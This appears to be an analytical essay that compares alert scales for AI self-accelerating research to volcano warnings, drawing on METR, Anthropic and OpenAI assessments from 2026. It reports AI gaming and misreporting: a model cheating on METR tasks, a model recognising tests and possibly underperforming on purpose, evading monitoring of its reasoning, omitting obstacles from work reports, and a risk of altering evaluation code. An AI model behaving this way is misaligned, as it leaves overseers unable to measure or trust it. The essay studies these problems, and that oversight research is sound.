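The most dramatic figure comes from informal polls, in which employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double their estimate for an earlier model a few months before. METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and a faster employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had already criticized a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for having too few respondents and badly framed questions, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

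Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks that the 12 may be about right. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubled pace:

1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. If the two used to contribute equally and computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.
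2. Better methods need researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally, the researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the current figure has to be higher still, perhaps about 10.

She calls the result very uncertain, and squaring makes it highly sensitive to the starting point. With the speed-up of 1.4 that includes other companies' models, methods would have to improve 1.8 times as fast and researchers would need to be only about 3 times as productive. The similarity between 10 and 12 therefore only weakly supports either number.

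METR's standard measure of AI ability gave an even wider range of results for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In June 2026 METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same way. According to R&D World, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, as it normally does at METR, and 71 hours if those attempts were left out, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. If they counted as success, it was more than 270 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts at almost seven working weeks.

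METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. A model that cheats at a task might or might not have been able to do it honestly, so the raw result needs an explanation before anyone can interpret it, as the low gas reading at Pinatubo did. Even a clear result would have measured programming in general, not the effect on AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that all public tests share this limit and that only evidence from inside AI companies can show how much AI speeds up AI development.

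### Whether progress can feed itself

The pace of AI development can double without continuing to rise. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model AI development in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* as a set of loops in which better AI improves research and better research improves AI. Whether the pace keeps rising depends on the strengths of the links in these loops, multiplied together.

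In an invented example, a 1% improvement in AI raises research output by 0.8%, and each extra 1% of research output improves AI by 0.9%. An initial gain of 1% then leads to a second gain of 0.72%, a third of 0.52%, and so on, for a total of about 3.6%. The loop speeds up progress, but the gains shrink because 0.8 × 0.9 is less than 1. If the product were more than 1, each gain would be larger than the last.

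Cunningham and his colleagues made a rough calculation in September 2026 and concluded that the loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves, though they seemed to be getting stronger. They also warned that AI might improve at the tests used in AI research without improving much at more valuable work. In that case, an index of test scores would rise faster than AI's ability to do the more valuable work.

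*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar measure, a "reproduction number" that compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. Above 1, improvements compound from one generation of models to the next. The number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can be very fast while it is below 1. A doubled pace is therefore evidence of a self-sustaining loop, but not proof. Measuring the parts of the loop separately, such as how much of an improvement carries over to the next model, would provide better evidence.

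Small experiments are also inconclusive. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) surveys systems that modify themselves. Some of them improved the way they produce later improvements in limited settings, but the studies did not show improvement that reliably accelerates.

Informed people read the signs very differently in September 2026. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry and that companies should slow down so that safety work could keep up. That same month, the writer Ramez Naam asked where the "intelligence explosion" was and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

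Amodei and Naam could both be right, since companies may use AI much more in research before their research gets much faster. METR's November findings favour Amodei's view in Anthropic's case, because they show faster research as well as heavier use of AI. They don't refute Naam on OpenAI, because METR did no comparable study there.

METR's findings also surprised forecasters. According to thezvi, the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

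### Thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold based on the pace of progress, which Cotra summarises as two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be automated research rather than more computing power or other resources. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic planned to have made its models harder to steal by that point and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development.

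People reached different verdicts on this threshold within a few months, partly because they were judging different things.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic, risk report | Models have not reached the threshold |
| Early November | Anthropic, share prospectus | "May imminently meet" it |
| 5 November | METR, review of the August report | Plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed it |
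| 6 November | Cotra | Already crossed |
| 9 November | Anthropic, system card for Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, though that is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic, amended prospectus | Met, judging by expected future models and the overall rate of progress |

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic's last two verdicts are compatible because the system card was about one model and the prospectus was about where the company's research was heading.

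The words "observe or expect" make the threshold partly a forecast, like the upper levels of the American volcano scale. This let Anthropic act before the evidence from its current models was complete, which is sensible if preparations take time. But outsiders cannot check the decision without knowing what the company expects. If METR is right about July, the announcement came nearly four months late.

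OpenAI grades what a model can do under its Preparedness Framework, which has thresholds called High and Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers two models, Astra and the lighter Sol. OpenAI determined that Astra met the High threshold for AI self-improvement and that Sol did not. Astra was the first model the company had released at that level.

OpenAI used five tests for this threshold, in two stages. In the first stage, a model has to find out why real OpenAI experiments failed and write small programs that run faster on an OpenAI chip. In the second, it has to shorten the training of a small language model, improve a model that is already trained, and build models for data competitions. thezvi thinks the tests are too few to give a full picture alone, but good enough when combined with experience from everyday use inside the company. He also notes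 that Astra and Sol were very close on OpenAI's version of the capabilities index but fell on different sides of the threshold.

Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that before OpenAI expanded Astra's use in its own programming work, it checked the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. These measures are less disruptive than a pause, so by the cost-to-loss rule they are worth taking even if dangerous self-acceleration is unlikely.

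An ability test can give earlier warning than a measure of pace, because a model has to be able to do research before it can speed research up. But a model that passes five tests may still do little to speed up research at a company limited mainly by computing power. Anthropic's threshold avoids this problem by measuring the speedup itself, though it can't give a warning until the speedup has appeared. A good scale would use both ability tests and measures of pace.

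Google's public statements are less specific. Its co-founder Sergey Brin said on 14 October that the company was starting to get onto a "treadmill" of recursive self-improvement. According to *2027*, by the blogger therandomarchivist, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors two weeks later that AI was already speeding up training and releases. Neither man gave a measurement, and executives have reason to sound optimistic on earnings calls.

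Lowering an AI alert would be harder than lowering a volcano alert. An alert based on Anthropic's threshold could in principle be lowered if progress slowed, but its scores rise in jumps as new models arrive, so a few months without a rise would be weak evidence of a slowdown. A rule for lowering the alert might require two or three successive models that show a slower pace. An alert based on an ability threshold, such as OpenAI's, would be even harder to lower, because a model that can do research today will still be able to do it next year. Developers can also relax a precaution because they have made the work safer. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable systems in the autumn and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

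### The same readings on a scale like Pinatubo's

The invented scale below follows the order of Pinatubo's, from faint unrest to an eruption in progress. It leaves out the time limits, which people at Pinatubo mistook for a countdown.

| Level | Meaning for one developer | What would justify it | Anthropic, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI does much of the research work, with no proven effect on the pace | Share of code written, or research led, by AI | Met |
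| 2 | Progress has sped up, and AI is probably a cause | Test scores over time, with computing power ruled out as the cause | Met, if METR's judgement is right |
| 3 | AI has doubled the pace, and the speed-up is still growing | The same scores for several new models, plus measurements of the feedback | Disputed |
| 4 | AI can do the most important research alone, and each gain leads to a larger one | Independent trials of whole research projects; feedback above 1 | No public evidence |
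| 5 | Models build their successors without people | Records of who did the work | Not met |

METR's finding on the cause of the acceleration plays the same role as the first gas measurements at Pinatubo. Faster progress at Anthropic could have come from more computing power, but METR ruled that out. This is enough for Level 2, although outsiders have to trust METR because the supporting evidence is mostly redacted. Level 1 is a poor warning by itself because more computing power, better data and more staff can together look like self-acceleration.

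Experts would disagree about Level 3. Cotra's reading supports it, as does Anthropic's determination of 10 November, at least on the basis of models still to come. Someone who prefers 1.4, or who counts only the part of the speed-up that AI caused, would stay at Level 2. The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values below and above a doubling, so more precise arithmetic will not settle the disagreement.

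Experts would also disagree about whether the speed-up is still growing. The published estimates rose from at least 1.5 to 1.7 and then 1.9 within a few weeks, but the confidence interval is wide enough that all three could reflect the same pace, and METR's figure was higher than the one before it because METR added newer models. Forecasting the next models' scores now would be a fairer test than re-examining the old ones.

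Nobody has published good evidence for Level 4, and the findings of METR and of Cunningham and colleagues both count against it. Cotra worries about how soon that could change. She writes that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, implies superintelligence within a year. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that conclusion, and its view of bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

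Other companies would need their own levels, as the zones on Montserrat had. OpenAI's High rating shows what Astra can do but not how much faster OpenAI's research has become, so it would support Level 1 without settling whether Level 2 applies. A single level for the whole industry would either overstate what is known about OpenAI and Google or understate what METR found at Anthropic.

In a preprint of 10 September 2026, Chinese researchers divided AI self-improvement into five levels, according to UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement*. The levels range from models whose development people mostly control to systems that improve their own process of improvement. The scale measures independence rather than danger, so it could describe a system that runs its own training but improves very slowly. Earlier in 2026, one such system raised a language model's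 test results slightly over four rounds.

Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, doubts that such experiments lead anywhere near the top of the scale. In elDiarioAR's *¿Puede la IA crearse a sí misma?* he says it is nonsense to think that AI will magically start to produce ever better AI, and argues that a system would also have to improve its hardware and pass demanding tests in the real world. This is a good argument against a runaway process inside a computer, but a weaker one against what METR measured, because Anthropic's employees supply the hardware and the real-world testing while AI speeds up the rest.

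### No past eruptions to learn from

The Bayesian calculation in the previous section requires knowing how often a doubled pace leads to a runaway process and how often it fades. Nobody knows these figures, because there are no completed cases of either. The late-2025 acceleration is a reason not to guess the figures too confidently, since METR thinks it began mostly because of factors other than AI.

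Forecasters could still build a track record on smaller predictions by publishing the speed-up they expect over the next six months, the share of research that AI will lead and the score of the next model, then comparing these with the results. Greenblatt's forecast was too low if METR's central estimate is right. A few years of such checks would show whose forecasts of the pace deserve trust, but not whether those people can foresee a sudden change in how the process works. Similarly, a good record of forecasting small eruptions is little evidence that someone can forecast very large ones.

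### Developers who grade themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI build the models, own the data and decide whether their own thresholds have been met, whereas a volcano observatory doesn't own or profit from the volcano it monitors. METR worked independently, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on the June test of GPT-5.6 Sol.

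Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them because the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. Volcano observatories don't face the second problem, since publishing a gas measurement can't make an eruption more likely. The risk of speeding up other companies is a serious reason to limit what the public sees, but not a reason to let the developer choose what to withhold. A regulator or another outside body could see the full evidence in confidence and publish only an alert level.

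METR, an outside reviewer, concluded that Anthropic's public August report "overall understates" the acceleration at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic had mixed incentives. It was about to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress attracts investors, but crossing its own threshold creates obligations and invites regulation. METR has a weaker conflict of interest. It takes no payment from AI companies but depends on them for access and for free use of their models.

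### Models that may recognise a test

Unlike a volcano, an AI model may behave differently when it is being measured. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 reports that the new Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than the previous one. It was also better in some tests at evading monitoring of its written reasoning, and both new models were more likely to leave obstacles they had met out of reports on their work.

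Reassuring results are therefore harder to trust. thezvi suspects that Astra recognised some biology tests and did worse on them than it could have. He also takes unchanged alignment scores, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend, as a sign that safety is declining, because he expects tests to become more misleading over time. He may be right, but an interpretation under which every result is alarming needs support from a second, independent sign, as with the gas at Pinatubo. For AI, the natural choice is how well a model does real work inside the company, where poor performance would be harder to explain as a reaction to being tested.

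The models may also affect the measurements used to track them. OpenAI's card describes a risk that a model could alter evaluation code or results, or mislead researchers about experiments, in ways that look like ordinary work. This would matter for a figure such as Anthropic's 26%, which came from ratings by its own models. There is no sign that the models rated dishonestly, but an alert scale should include some measurements that people make themselves.

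### Slowing down and the problem of false alarms

An evacuation protects people without affecting the magma, but slowing AI research changes the process the alert tracks. If no runaway acceleration follows a pause, it could be unclear whether the pause prevented it or was unnecessary.

Anthropic's measures of November 2026 will be hard to judge for this reason. To improve security and alignment, the company delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse. Amodei said that no incident prompted the delay and that it would last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. If nothing goes wrong with the model, critics and supporters could still disagree about whether the delay was unnecessary or prevented a problem.

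If Anthropic stated the purpose of its delay beforehand, by listing the security and alignment tests that the next model has to pass, outsiders could check whether the extra weeks had improved the results, even if they never learned what would have happened without the delay. They could also make a rough comparison with companies that didn't pause, such as Google, which released four models between mid-October and 18 November. If Google's research speeds up further and stays under control, the case for Anthropic's delay weakens.

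One company can't do much alone, because the rest of the industry is a little like magma, which the company can watch but can't stop. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that pauses therefore risks letting a less careful rival take the lead, and the pause adds little safety if the rival's research accelerates anyway. In June, Anthropic had called for a way to slow or pause development worldwide that everyone could verify.

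Amodei's more specific proposal is a waiting period. Anthropic no longer allows a newly trained model that advances the frontier to work on future models for the first 14 days, except in safety research. He wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days and to let a qualified agency extend the wait. He compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

A fixed wait after each new AI model slows development most when models are arriving fastest, which is when a delay is most needed. In an invented example, each model takes half as long to build as the one before, starting at 60 days. Ten generations would take about 120 days in total, with most of them arriving in the last few weeks. A 14-day wait after each model would stretch this to 260 days, and a 60-day wait to 720. The wait makes little difference to the first model but sets a minimum time between later ones, so they can never follow each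 other within hours. The real delay would be shorter, because older models could keep working on the next one during the wait.

A waiting period also avoids some of the trouble with alert levels, because it applies to every new frontier model and nobody has to decide first whether acceleration has become dangerous. The agency would need evidence only to extend the wait, and 60 or 90 days would give outside testers time to collect some. But the rule needs to define which models advance the frontier, and a company could try to avoid it by releasing many small updates.

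Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei has a plan for controlling AI but none for controlling the officials who would hold that power. He also expects that if rules target the largest developers, those companies will end up writing them and shutting others out. The concern about officials is reasonable, and published criteria for extending a wait would partly answer it, since a company could then challenge an extension that didn't meet the criteria. The concern about established companies is harder to answer while they hold nearly all the evidence needed to set those criteria.
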